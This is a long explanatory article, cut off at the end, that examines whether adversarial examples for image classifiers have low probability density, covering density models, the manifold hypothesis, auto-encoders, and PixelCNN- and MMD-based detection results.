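# Density-based explanations of adversarial examples

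## Images, probability density, adversarial examples and auto-encoders

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier, usually a neural network trained on labelled images, gives it the wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after finding that they could make accurate networks mislabel every image they tried with changes that people could hardly see. According to the density-based explanation, adversarial examples have much lower probability density than ordinary images, so the classifier has not been trained on anything like them. If so, an auto-encoder, a network trained to reproduce clean images, should fail to reproduce the alteration, and researchers have tried to use that failure to detect adversarial examples or repair them.

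### Images as points

A digital image is a list of numbers. A 28×28 greyscale image has 784 of them, one brightness value per pixel, each usually a whole number from 0 to 255. A colour image has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so a 32×32 colour image has 3,072. If we treat each value as a coordinate, the image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, and a slight change to the image moves the point a short distance.

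Much of the experimental work uses one of three image datasets. MNIST contains 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet contains photographs of a thousand kinds of object, often at 224×224 pixels, which makes 150,528 values per image.

There are 256³⁰⁷², or roughly 10⁷⁴⁰⁰, possible colour images of 32×32 pixels, and nearly all of them look like television static.

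### Probability density and the distribution of natural images

Probability density is probability per unit of volume around a point. Safari Books Online's *Chapter 6. Probability Density Functions* compares it with density in physics, which has to be multiplied by a volume to give a mass, just as a probability density has to be multiplied by a volume to give a probability. A density can therefore be larger than 1, and its value depends on the units. Rescaling the colour values from 0–255 to 0–1 multiplies every density in the 3,072-dimensional space by 255³⁰⁷² but doesn't change the ratio between the densities of two images, so comparisons between images mean more than any single value.

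How often a kind of image occurs depends as much on the volume of image space it occupies as on its probability density. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, estimated the density of all 50,000 images in an ImageNet test set, shrunk to 64×64 greyscale, and found that the highest density was about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times the lowest. Images at both extremes can appear in the same set because there are so many possible low-density images that they can be common as a group.

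Researchers who refer to a distribution of natural images treat whatever produces the pictures for a task (cameras, subjects, the people who choose what to keep) as a random process that yields some images more often than others. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, call an image natural for a task if that process generates it with non-negligible probability. For a handwritten-digit task, the natural images are digits, so even a clear photograph of a tiger is not natural. Nobody knows the process well enough to write it as a formula, so Meng and Chen, like everyone else in the field, have to use existing datasets in its place.

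What researchers can do is train a density model, which learns from clean images and then assigns a likelihood, or an estimate of one, to any image. Some models treat the colour values as whole numbers and give a true probability. Others treat them as continuous and give a density, which one converts by multiplying by the volume of the small cell around each whole-number point, on the assumption that the density hardly varies inside the cell. Either figure is far too extreme to handle directly, so people work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood, and often report it as bits per dimension:

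bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / (number of colour values in x)

More bits per dimension means that an image is less probable. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 values at every position would give every image 8 bits per dimension. Guth and colleagues measured an average of 4.20 on their greyscale images, and estimate from this that about 10⁵¹⁸⁰ of the 10⁹⁸⁶⁰ possible images of that size are natural images. Large differences in probability look small in this measure because it is divided by the number of values in the image. In a 32×32 colour image, a difference of 0.01 bits per dimension makes one image more than a billion times as probable as the other.

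Guth and colleagues tested such estimates by splitting their training data into two halves and training a model on each. Once each model had seen 100,000 images, the two gave almost the same value to any given image, so the estimates depend little on which images the model was trained on. Both models could still be wrong in the same direction, and no one can check this without the true density. Guth and colleagues also warn that details of image preparation and of the conversion between density and probability can change published averages by half a bit per dimension or more, so comparisons are safest within one model and one dataset.

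Covariate shift occurs when test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs but the rule for the correct label stays the same. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier trained on MNIST digits and then used to read house numbers in street photographs.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The perturbation is the difference between an adversarial example and the clean image it came from. Researchers limit its size with a perturbation budget, written ε, and measure that size in several ways. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, the L² distance is the straight-line distance between the two images, treated as points, and the L⁰ distance is the number of pixels that differ. All of them only roughly approximate what people notice, and Meng and Chen found no agreement on which is best.

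The L∞ budget comes up most often below. With ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, a setting that Song and colleagues use, no colour value may change by more than 8 steps, about 3% of the range. Each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image can still take up to 17 levels, so the budget allows as many as 10³⁷⁸⁰ different images around a single photograph.

Some definitions require more than an alteration and a wrong label. Meng and Chen also require that an adversarial example not be a natural image for the task, which is a sensible way to exclude the mistakes that any classifier makes on ordinary pictures. But this condition places adversarial examples outside the natural images by definition, and that is a large part of what the density explanation needs to show. The plainer definition lets us measure whether adversarial examples fall outside the natural images.

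Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe for an attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

In this formula x is the clean image, y its correct label, and L the loss, which training reduces and which grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓ L gives, for each colour value, how the loss would respond to a small increase in that value. The attack uses only the sign of each entry. In a single step, it moves each colour value by ε in the direction that would raise the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues used this attack to change the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph. Their ε was equal to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

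Iterative attacks take many smaller steps of this kind, recomputing the gradient at each step and clipping the result to stay within the budget. Minimum-distance attacks, such as DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, search for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label. The original method of Szegedy and colleagues was a minimum-distance attack. It was also targeted, meaning that the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. For example, they made a network label a series of unrelated photographs as "ostrich". In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as success.

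All these methods need the classifier's gradients, so the attacker must know its weights or have a similar network to approximate them with. In a defence-aware attack, the attacker also knows about any detector or repair step that protects the classifier. The distinction matters when interpreting reports of successful defences, because an attacker who is unaware of a defence is not trying to evade it.

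The effect of a perturbation depends mostly on its direction. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still labelled 51% correctly. Perturbations found by optimisation, about one-sixteenth as large, reduced accuracy to zero.

### The data manifold

A handwritten 1 can lean, be longer or shorter, be thicker or thinner, sit a little to the left, or have a hook or a base. These add up to perhaps ten kinds of variation, while the image has 784 pixel values. Varying those ten things smoothly would trace out a curved ten-dimensional surface inside the 784-dimensional space of images, much as a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold, and the number of independent directions along it its intrinsic dimension.

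The manifold hypothesis is the conjecture that natural images in general behave like this. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) describes real data as concentrated near a manifold of much lower dimension than the space around it, with a density that should drop sharply away from the manifold. A change along the manifold, such as a slightly stronger slant, is called on-manifold, while one that leads away from it, such as scattered grey specks, is called off-manifold.

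One can estimate the intrinsic dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with radius. Doubling the radius takes in four times as many points on a flat sheet and eight times as many in a solid. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied such a method with between 3 and 20 neighbours per image and got the following ranges.

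| Dataset | Values per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 |

They also tried the method on dog pictures made by an image generator in which only ten input numbers could vary, and the estimates settled near ten, as they should.

The exact figures are uncertain because estimates of intrinsic dimension can depend heavily on the method. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight methods on 6,742 images of the digit 1, for which the accepted range is 8 to 11. Seven gave estimates between about 8 and 15, and the eighth gave 85. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) found that in most common datasets the estimated dimension differs widely between classes, which fits a set of separate manifolds better than a single one.

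Guth and colleagues measured dimension around individual images by adding noise and counting the directions in which an ideal noise-removal program could not remove it. High-density images had low-dimensional surroundings, but low-density images had nearly as many free directions as pixels, even with fairly large amounts of noise. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that all natural images lie on a thin sheet. Part of the disagreement with Pope and colleagues probably comes from scale, since distances between photographs are large and the noise around one photograph can be very small. The manifold is best treated as a useful approximation that fits digits well and detailed photographs less well.

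Where images do lie near a low-dimensional surface, random noise is almost entirely off-manifold. From a point on a ten-dimensional surface in 784 dimensions, a small step in a random direction has, on average, only 10/784 of its squared length along the surface, a little over 1%. An attacker does not choose directions at random, so the claim that adversarial perturbations are also almost entirely off-manifold needs separate evidence.

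### Auto-encoders and reconstruction error

An auto-encoder is a neural network whose training task is to output a copy of its input. It has two parts. The encoder f turns the image x into a shorter list of numbers, the code, and the decoder g turns the code back into an image, the reconstruction. Training adjusts both parts together to make the squared differences between images and reconstructions as small as possible, summed over the training set:

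minimise Σ ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

An auto-encoder needs some constraint, because a network that copies every value straight through has no error on any input but has learned nothing about images. The classical constraint is a narrow code. Suppose the code for a 784-pixel digit has 30 numbers. These are enough if digits vary in about a dozen ways, but too few for an arbitrary pattern of 784 values. To do well on its training images, the network therefore has to use the 30 numbers to represent the ways in which digits actually differ. Other designs allow a code at least as large as the input and restrict it differently, for instance with a penalty that keeps most of its entries near zero.

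The denoising auto-encoder changes the task instead. During training, the network receives each image with random noise added or some pixels blanked out, and has to produce the clean original. Copying the input no longer gives a good score because the input contains the damage, so the network must use what it has learned about clean images to identify the damaged parts. The damage is random, and training requires no adversarial examples.

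The reconstruction error of an image is the distance between the image and the auto-encoder's output for it, ‖x − g(f(x))‖. One can compute it for any input without a label or classifier. Bengio and colleagues say training should produce a low error on new images of the same kind as the training images and a high error on most other inputs. Training directly minimizes only the error on the training images, so a high error elsewhere has to come from the constraint on the auto-encoder.

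## The claim that adversarial examples have low probability density

### From rare pockets to a testable hypothesis

Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced the term "adversarial examples" in 2013, suggested that these examples occupy low-probability "pockets" around ordinary images. Random sampling near an image would almost never hit a pocket, but an optimiser can find one. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, or fractions. There is a fraction between any two numbers, yet a number picked at random from a continuous range has zero chance of being one. Similarly, adversarial images might be too rare to turn up in a test set and still lie close to every image in it.

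Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrated this claim with a classifier that tells positive numbers from negative ones. It is right about every irrational number and wrong about every rational number, so it makes no mistakes on randomly chosen test numbers, even though there are mistakes arbitrarily close to each of them. Tanay and Griffin objected that nobody had explained why a neural network would learn such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues had only suggested that the strong non-linearity of deep networks makes it possible.

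The analogy also has little to do with probability density. A bell curve is just as high at a fraction as at the irrational numbers beside it. Fractions are rare because they have zero total length on the number line, even where the density is high. The pockets idea was therefore a claim about the total probability of a set of images, which can be small because the set itself is small.

Later work gave little reason to think that the set of adversarial examples is small. According to Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio found that the pockets are fairly large and continuous. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* calls the small pockets a myth, on the grounds that classifiers mislabel most arbitrary points in image space. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how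 much the images that a network confidently assigns to one class can vary. They started from random static and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 classifier assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence, then repeated this many times. They measured variation with the participation ratio, which is 1 if a set of images varies along a single direction and 3,072 if it varies equally along all of them. The ratio was about 3,060 for the generated images and about 10 for real photographs of one class. The region that the network confidently assigns to a class therefore extends in almost every direction, including into static.

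Goodfellow and colleagues had come closer to a claim about density in 2014. They compared trained networks to a Potemkin village, a façade that works on naturally occurring data but fails at points that do not have high probability. They were referring to the probability of each individual point. But they argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, and did not base this explanation on their remark about probability.

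Meng and Chen inferred from the manifold hypothesis that adversarial examples are off the data manifold with high probability. They gave two ways this could produce a wrong label. An input far from the manifold may not show a digit at all, but a digit classifier still has to choose one of its ten labels. An input close to the manifold may still show a readable digit, but a classifier that does not generalize correctly to inputs just off the manifold will mislabel it. Small perturbations would mostly cause the second kind of mistake.

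Song and colleagues then proposed that adversarial examples, though they differ little from clean images, largely lie in low-probability regions of the distribution that generated the training data, and that they fool classifiers mainly because of covariate shift. The claim about location is testable because a density model can assign a likelihood to each image. This sets it apart from most rival explanations. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists several of them, including that networks are too non-linear, too linear, or trained on too few examples, and says that none offers a simple, intuitive explanation that experiments can test. The claim about covariate shift is harder to test because an image's likelihood doesn't show why a classifier mislabelled it.

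### Low density, off the manifold, or a different distribution

Researchers often conflate the claims that adversarial examples have low density, that they lie off the manifold, and that they come from a different distribution. Meng and Chen define natural images as those with non-negligible probability, then identify the set of these images with a manifold. Song and colleagues describe images with low likelihood as lying outside the training distribution. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) refers to training data "distribution/manifolds". These claims need different kinds of evidence, and any of them can hold without the others.

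A single image has low density only relative to other images. An adversarial example may have a lower density than the clean image it came from, or than clean images in general. The first condition is much easier to meet.

Being off the manifold is a geometric property that usually, but not always, goes with low density. A 7 written at a bizarre slant is on the manifold of digits but still improbable. An image very slightly off the manifold, close to a very common way of writing a 7, may well be more probable than the slanted one. Serban and colleagues concluded in 2018 that no study had properly shown adversarial examples to be off the manifold, even though several groups had built detectors on that assumption. Salvatore and colleagues add that being off the manifold can't fully explain adversarial examples, since others have found some on the manifold.

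A difference in distribution is a property of a whole set of images or of the process that produces them. If nearly all adversarial examples have much lower density than clean images usually do, the two distributions must differ. But the distributions could also differ without adversarial examples having low density. For example, fifty ordinary 7s have a different distribution from MNIST as a whole, though none of them is an improbable digit.

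Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued by contradiction in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples do not follow the distribution the classifier learned for their class. If they did, the classifier would label them correctly, and it does not. But the same reasoning applies to any mistakes, including ordinary photographs that a classifier gets wrong. Grosse and colleagues even hold that adversarial examples are consistent with the real distribution of their class, because a slightly altered image of a cat still shows a cat, and that they differ only from the learned distribution. Song and colleagues claim nearly the opposite, that adversarial examples are improbable under the real distribution.

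Grosse and colleagues also tested directly whether adversarial and ordinary inputs have different distributions, using the maximum mean discrepancy. This test finds the function, within a chosen family, whose average differs most between two sets of inputs, then checks whether resampling the same data produces gaps as large by chance. Sets of 50 adversarial inputs were often enough to reveal a difference on MNIST, Android malware and medical data. The test can't identify a single adversarial input, because one input gives almost no information about the distribution it came from.

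Even this weaker claim depended on the details of the test. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) started from reports that the test could not tell adversarial data from natural data. They replaced its standard measure of similarity between images with one based on a neural network, tuned the test to be as sensitive as possible, and allowed for the possibility that adversarial examples are not independent. With these changes, the test did find a difference. These results do not show whether the individual images have low density, the claim Song and colleagues set out to test.

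### The transfer argument

Song and colleagues start their argument from the fact that adversarial examples often transfer. An image altered to fool one classifier frequently fools others, including ones with a different architecture.

1. Adversarial examples transfer between classifiers.
2. Adversarial examples therefore have some property that does not depend on the particular classifier.
3. This property may be low density under the distribution of training images.
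4. If so, training supplied few examples in those regions.
5. Classifiers trained on the same data are all unfamiliar with the same regions, so they tend to make mistakes there together.

Researchers have measured step 1 many times. Song and colleagues introduce step 3 as a guess ("one possibility") and then test it with PixelCNN, a density model. The other steps are inferences.

An obvious alternative to step 2 is that the classifiers may learn similar functions from similar data, so an attack on one works on the others whatever the density of the image. Goodfellow and colleagues explain transfer in roughly this way in their linearity account.

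Adversarial examples also transfer far from completely between networks, which is hard to explain from the images alone. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked two networks that each mislabel only about 1% of clean MNIST digits, one of which was also trained on adversarial examples. The ordinary network mislabelled 89.4% of the adversarial examples made for a network of its own kind, but only 40.9% of those made for the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network mislabelled 19.6% of the examples made for the ordinary one. All these rates are far above 1%, so the examples do partly transfer. But an image has the same density whichever network classifies it. Unless the two attacks produced images of very different density, much of the effect must come from fitting the perturbation to a particular network.

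Step 4 is nearly true by definition, since a low-density region gets few training examples for its volume. But training examples are sparse around clean images too. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images in an enormous space, so a typical test photograph almost certainly has no training image within ε = 8 of it. Classifiers still label most of these photographs correctly. A lack of nearby examples therefore can't be enough to cause a mistake, and the argument needs a further reason why classifiers generalize to new clean images but not to perturbed ones.

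In step 5, Song and colleagues refer to classifiers trained on the same dataset. Szegedy and colleagues also found transfer between networks trained on separate sets of images. This is consistent with the argument, because two samples from one distribution will be sparse in the same regions. But the argument doesn't explain why unfamiliarity should lead different classifiers to make mistakes on the same images rather than on different ones. Unfamiliarity also doesn't always cause mistakes. Random noise lowers the likelihood of an image too, and most classifiers handle it well. Serban and colleagues point out that common methods for reducing covariate shift inside neural networks don't help against adversarial examples. This counts somewhat against the covariate-shift account, though a method that handles one kind of shift may not handle another.

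### How an invisible change can lower the density enormously

An image can become vastly less probable while looking the same, because its log-density is a sum of contributions from thousands of colour values. A small decrease in each contribution adds up to a huge decrease in the total.

We can work this out exactly in a simplified case. Suppose that every clean image is a fixed average image plus a deviation at each of its n = 3,072 colour values. The deviations z₁, z₂, …, zₙ are independent and follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of σ = 0.02, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. The log-density of an image is then

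log p(x) = constant − (z₁² + z₂² + … + zₙ²) / 2σ²

An attack with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale now shifts each value up or down by δ = 8/255, or about 0.031. If sᵢ is +1 for an upward shift and −1 for a downward one, each deviation changes from zᵢ to zᵢ + sᵢδ, and the log-density changes by

−(δ/σ²)(s₁z₁ + s₂z₂ + … + sₙzₙ) − nδ²/2σ²

Suppose also that the direction of each shift is unrelated to the deviation already there. The terms in the first bracket are then as often positive as negative, so they average out to zero. The last term is always negative and lowers the log density by 3,072 × 1.23, or about 3,780 nats. Each nat is a factor of e (about 2.72) in density, so the image becomes about 10¹⁶⁴⁰ times less probable.

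No single value changes remarkably. The shift is about 1.6 standard deviations, and 12% of the values in a clean image are at least that far from their average. The shift lowers the log density by an average of 1.23 nats per value, which is a factor of about 3.4 in density. Across all 3,072 values, these factors multiply to more than 10^1,600.

The average fall of 3,780 nats is about 96 times the standard deviation of log-density among clean images, which is √(n/2), or about 39 nats, in this model. The ratio is this large because the fall grows in proportion to the number of colour values, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. For an image with a single colour value, the same shift would lower the log-density by 1.23 nats on average, against a standard deviation of 0.71, and nobody could reliably detect it.

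Distances from the average image show the same thing. Almost all clean images in this model are about 1.11 units away, with a typical variation of only 0.014. The perturbation is 1.74 units long and nearly at right angles to the image's deviation from the average, so by Pythagoras the altered image is about 2.06 units away, far outside the thin shell that contains the clean images.

Much depends on the assumption that the shifts are unrelated to the deviations. An attacker with the same budget could instead move every value towards its average and stop there, which would raise the log-density by almost 1,500 nats, so the budget alone doesn't force the density down. Song and colleagues give a reason to expect the assumption to hold roughly for ordinary attacks. They trained the density model and the classifier separately, so the directions that make an image more probable should have little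 to do with the directions that change its label. However, an attacker with access to both models can look for directions that make the image more probable and also change its label.

The calculation also doesn't involve a classifier. Shifts chosen by tossing a coin would lower the density just as much, so the calculation shows how a perturbed image can become improbable but not why a network mislabels it.

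### What changes when pixels depend on one another

Pixels in real photographs are not independent, since neighbouring values tend to be similar. A colour value also varies across a collection of photographs by far more than 0.02. If the standard deviation in the calculation were 0.25 and the values were still independent, the average fall would be only 24 nats, less than the spread of 39, and the perturbation would be hard to distinguish from normal differences between images. The figure of 0.02 makes more sense as the standard deviation of the part of a value that its neighbours don't predict.

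Dependence makes the cost of a perturbation vary with its direction. For any Gaussian distribution, the average fall in log-density is

½ × the sum, over all directions of variation, of (length of the perturbation along that direction)² / (variance of clean images along it)

If two neighbouring pixels each have a standard deviation of 0.02 and their correlation is 0.9, brightening both by 8/255 lowers their log density by only about 1.3 nats on average, because such pixels usually brighten together. Brightening one and darkening the other by the same amount lowers it by about 25 nats. If the pixels were independent, either change would lower it by about 2.5 nats. A smooth change of brightness across a photograph therefore lowers the log density much less than a fine speckle of the same amplitude.

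The difference is likely to be extreme in real images. Salvatore and colleagues found that photographs of a single CIFAR-10 class vary substantially along only about 10 of 3,072 directions, or about 20 by a different method. The variance along most of the remaining directions is tiny, so even a short step along one of them can greatly lower the density. According to Tanay and Griffin, strong adversarial examples arise along these low-variance directions. A classifier can tilt its boundary along such a direction without losing accuracy on clean images, and the tilt can bring the boundary very close to the data. If this is how attacks on deep networks succeed, adversarial perturbations should lower the density even more than the independent model suggests.

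The simplified images also appear to be less predictable than real ones. They have about 4.4 bits per dimension, while Song and colleagues' density model gives clean CIFAR-10 test images an average of 3.0. A fall of 3,780 nats is about 1.8 bits per dimension, and the same shift should stand out more where values are easier to predict. However, a Gaussian distribution assigns very low density to large deviations, which are normal at the many abrupt edges in photographs.

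The biggest difference is in how much log density varies among clean images. For a Gaussian distribution over 3,072 values, its standard deviation is 39 nats however strongly the values depend on one another, and even among 50,000 clean images, the most and least probable would differ by only a few hundred nats. Photographs vary much more, from an empty sky to a gravel path, and Guth and colleagues found a range of about 32,000 nats among greyscale photographs. A fall of 3,780 nats from the top of that range would cover only about an eighth of it. An altered picture of an empty sky could therefore be far less probable than the original and still more probable than an unaltered photograph of gravel.

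## Measuring the density of adversarial images

Testing whether adversarial examples have low density requires a density model sensitive enough to detect changes of a few brightness levels. Song and colleagues used PixelCNN, a neural network that can generate images and compute the exact probability it assigns to any image. They trained it only on clean CIFAR-10 images, without information about the attacks or the targeted classifier.

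### How PixelCNN assigns a probability

PixelCNN puts the colour values of an image in a fixed order, row by row from the top, and predicts each value from the ones before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Every distribution over images can be factorised this way, so using the formula requires no assumptions about photographs. The network learns the individual factors. In the version Song and colleagues used, each factor comes from a list of 256 probabilities, one for each level the colour value could take. The product is therefore a probability rather than a density.

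Suppose an image had only three values, and the network gave them probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. The image would have a probability of 1/64, which is 6 bits, or 2 bits per dimension.

A perturbation lowers this probability in two ways. In a patch of clear sky with neighbouring values of 200, 201 and 200, the network should give most of its probability to levels near 200. An attack with ε = 8 could change them to 208, 193 and 208, each much less likely at its position. The altered values also make later predictions worse, because the network predicts from a jagged patch instead of a smooth one and spreads its probability over more levels.

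### Clean and attacked images at ε = 8

Song and colleagues attacked a ResNet, a common type of deep image classifier, with 62 layers and 92% accuracy on clean test images. They used the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The basic iterative method repeats the gradient-sign step, here ten times with one brightness level per step. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are minimum-distance attacks, so Song and colleagues clipped their results to the same budget of 8.

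PixelCNN assigned systematically lower likelihoods to the attacked images than to the clean ones. The separation was clearest for the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method. The likelihoods of DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images also differed significantly from those of clean images, but overlapped with them more. Song and colleagues published these comparisons as histograms and curves rather than as a detection rate for each attack.

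They counted images above one cut-off, 4.5 bits per dimension. Of 10,000 clean test images, 175 exceeded it. After random noise with the same budget was added, 9,874 of the same images did, and the classifier still labelled most of those correctly.

The gap between 4.5 and the clean average of 3.0 looks small, but simple arithmetic (not a measurement from the paper) shows how much probability it represents:

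(4.5 − 3.0) × 3,072 = 4,608 bits, and 2⁴⁶⁰⁸ ≈ 10¹³⁸⁷

An image at the cut-off is therefore about 10¹³⁸⁷ times less probable than one at the average. Per colour value, the difference is only a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. This difference of 1.5 bits per dimension is close to the fall of 1.8 bits in the simplified Gaussian calculation above, although that calculation assumed a standard deviation.

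The ratio is inconclusive because 175 unaltered test images, or 1.75% of the test set, are at least this improbable. Huge likelihood ratios between two images are normal, so an image's likelihood needs to be compared with the whole range for clean images.

This also helps explain why DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images are harder to separate. In the Gaussian calculation, log-density falls on average with the square of the perturbation. A shift of 2 levels per value instead of 8 would lower it by one-sixteenth as much, about 236 nats, or 0.11 bits per dimension, which is far less than the differences in log-density among ordinary photographs.

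The attacks that were harder to detect lowered the classifier's accuracy more. At ε = 8, the classifier's accuracy fell to 15% under the fast gradient sign method, 6% under DeepFool and 0% under Carlini-Wagner. If the size of the fall in density determined how often the classifier failed, we would expect the fast gradient sign method to lower accuracy the most.

### From a likelihood to a p-value

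To decide whether a single image is suspiciously improbable, Song and colleagues ranked it against the training images. Let N be the number of training images and T the number whose probability under PixelCNN is no higher than that of the new image. The p-value is

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

Suppose there are nine training images, with 2.2, 2.5, 2.7, 2.8, 3.0, 3.1, 3.3, 3.6 and 4.1 bits per dimension. A new image with 3.5 is more probable than two of them, so T = 2 and p = 3/10. A new image with 4.5 is less probable than all nine, so T = 0 and p = 1/10, the lowest possible value with nine images. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the lowest possible value is about 0.00002.

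If the new image comes from the same distribution as the training images, every rank is equally likely. Rejecting images with p below 0.05 should then reject about 5% of clean images, even if PixelCNN models photographs poorly. A poor model does, however, make the test worse at catching attacks.

PixelCNN was trained on the same images used for comparison. If it had partly memorised them, it would give them higher probabilities than equally ordinary new images, and even clean new images would tend to get low p-values. Song and colleagues checked this with clean test images and found p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected without memorisation.

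The ratio of 10¹³⁸⁷ corresponds to a much less extreme p-value. About 1.75% of clean test images have more than 4.5 bits per dimension, and the training images should be similar, so an image with 4.5 bits per dimension would have a p-value of roughly 0.018. A detector that rejects the least probable 5% of images would reject it, but one that rejects only the least probable 1% would accept it.

The test is also one-sided. Song and colleagues note that PixelCNN easily detects perturbations that lower an image's probability, but not ones that raise it. A smoother, more predictable image gets a high p-value even if someone has perturbed it.

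### Rejecting improbable digits and photographs

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built the density model into the classifier. An ordinary classifier learns only how likely each label is for a given image, whereas theirs estimates p(x, y), the joint density of an image x and a label y. It chooses the label with the highest p(x, y). Summing p(x, y) over all labels gives p(x), the density of the image. The model is a variational auto-encoder, which treats its code as random and so defines a distribution over images.

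Li and colleagues' simplest detector, marginal detection, rejects an image if −log p(x) is above a threshold. They set the threshold so that the detector rejected 5% of clean training images. They then attacked the classifiers without taking the detector into account, and counted how many of the successful attacks it caught. They used MNIST and a two-class task of CIFAR-10 airplanes and frogs. They chose only two CIFAR-10 classes because two of their generative classifiers labelled fewer than half of the images correctly on the full ten-class task.

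The table shows the lowest and highest detection rates across four generative classifiers, which differ in how the image, code and label depend on one another. PGD (projected gradient descent) is an iterative attack much like the basic iterative method. The budgets are rounded to brightness levels on the 0–255 scale.

| Task | Budget | Gradient-sign attacks caught | PGD attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
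| MNIST | 26 | 37–53% | 34–58% |
| MNIST | 51 | 80–93% | 50–88% |
| MNIST | 77 | 100% | 84–98% |
| Airplane or frog | 5 | 9–19% | 7–18% |
| Airplane or frog | 13 | 6–16% | 6–13% |
| Airplane or frog | 26 | 17–39% | 8–14% |
| Airplane or frog | 51 | 99–100% | 33–43% |

Rejecting images at random would catch about 5% of attacks. Marginal detection does much better than that on digits, although the larger perturbations are plainly visible. On photographs, it is barely better than chance at a perturbation budget of 13, whereas PixelCNN separated gradient-sign images from clean ones at a smaller budget of 8.

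The density models probably explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues blame the squared error per pixel, which their auto-encoders use to compare an image with its reconstruction. Using this error is equivalent to assuming a Gaussian distribution around the reconstruction. If the auto-encoder can only produce a blurred version of a photograph, the error is already large for clean images, and a small perturbation adds little to it. The Gaussian calculation gave a similar result with a standard deviation of 0.25. Digits on a plain black background are easier to reproduce, so stray grey pixels stand out.

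Attacking through the density model might also explain some of the low detection rates, but it can't be the main reason. The attacks used the gradients of a classifier that is also the density model, so they might have avoided regions to which the model assigns low density. PixelCNN, by contrast, had no connection to the classifier it was tested with. But when Li and colleagues trained a separate network to imitate each classifier, attacked the imitation with PGD, and transferred the resulting images to the original, a related detector caught only 5–11% of the successful attacks on airplanes and frogs at a budget of 13.

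A related detector, logit detection, uses p(x, y), where y is the label the classifier chose, instead of the p(x) used in marginal detection. A 4 that the classifier labels a 9 may be a fairly probable digit but an improbable 9. Against Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST, at a medium setting of the attack, logit detection caught 22–34% and marginal detection caught 11–21%.

The Carlini-Wagner results also show that detection rates need careful interpretation. At the attack's weakest setting, marginal detection caught 35–53% of successful attacks, far more than at the medium setting. But at the weakest setting the classifiers still labelled 97–99% of digits correctly, about as many as without an attack. Most of the "successful attacks" were probably digits the classifiers would have mislabelled anyway, and some of these are likely to be badly written and improbable.

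A third detector compares the classifier's output probabilities with the average output for clean images of the same class. It caught 91–96% of the medium Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST. These attacks tend to stop as soon as the wrong label is slightly ahead, so the classifier's confidence is low. This detector doesn't use the density of the image and would work with an ordinary classifier.

Li and colleagues got much better results on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 by modelling features instead of pixels. Features are the numbers that a network computes from an image in its intermediate layers. They trained their density models on features from VGG16, an existing image classifier. With features from its ninth convolutional layer, marginal detection caught 96–97% of successful PGD attacks at a budget of 13, but only 28–29% of gradient-sign attacks.

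With features, PGD images are easier to detect than gradient-sign images, whereas the reverse was true with pixels at the larger budgets. The gradient-sign attack changes the pixels a great deal because it moves almost every colour value by the full budget, but PGD usually disturbs the network more with the same budget. An image can therefore be improbable under a density model of pixels but not under a density model of features, or vice versa.

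### Comparing batches of images

Grosse and colleagues and Gao and colleagues used tests that don't need a density model. However, these tests compare whole batches of images, whereas the p-value of Song and colleagues can be computed for a single image.

These tests need batches because they look for differences between averages. If an attack shifts a measured quantity by half a standard deviation, the shift is smaller than the normal variation between individual images. But the average of 50 independent images varies by only 1/√50, or about 0.14, standard deviations, so the same shift is about 3.5 times the normal variation of the average.

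The maximum mean discrepancy can be computed from a measure of similarity between images, called a kernel:

MMD² = (average similarity of two clean images) + (average similarity of two incoming images) − 2 × (average similarity of a clean and an incoming image)

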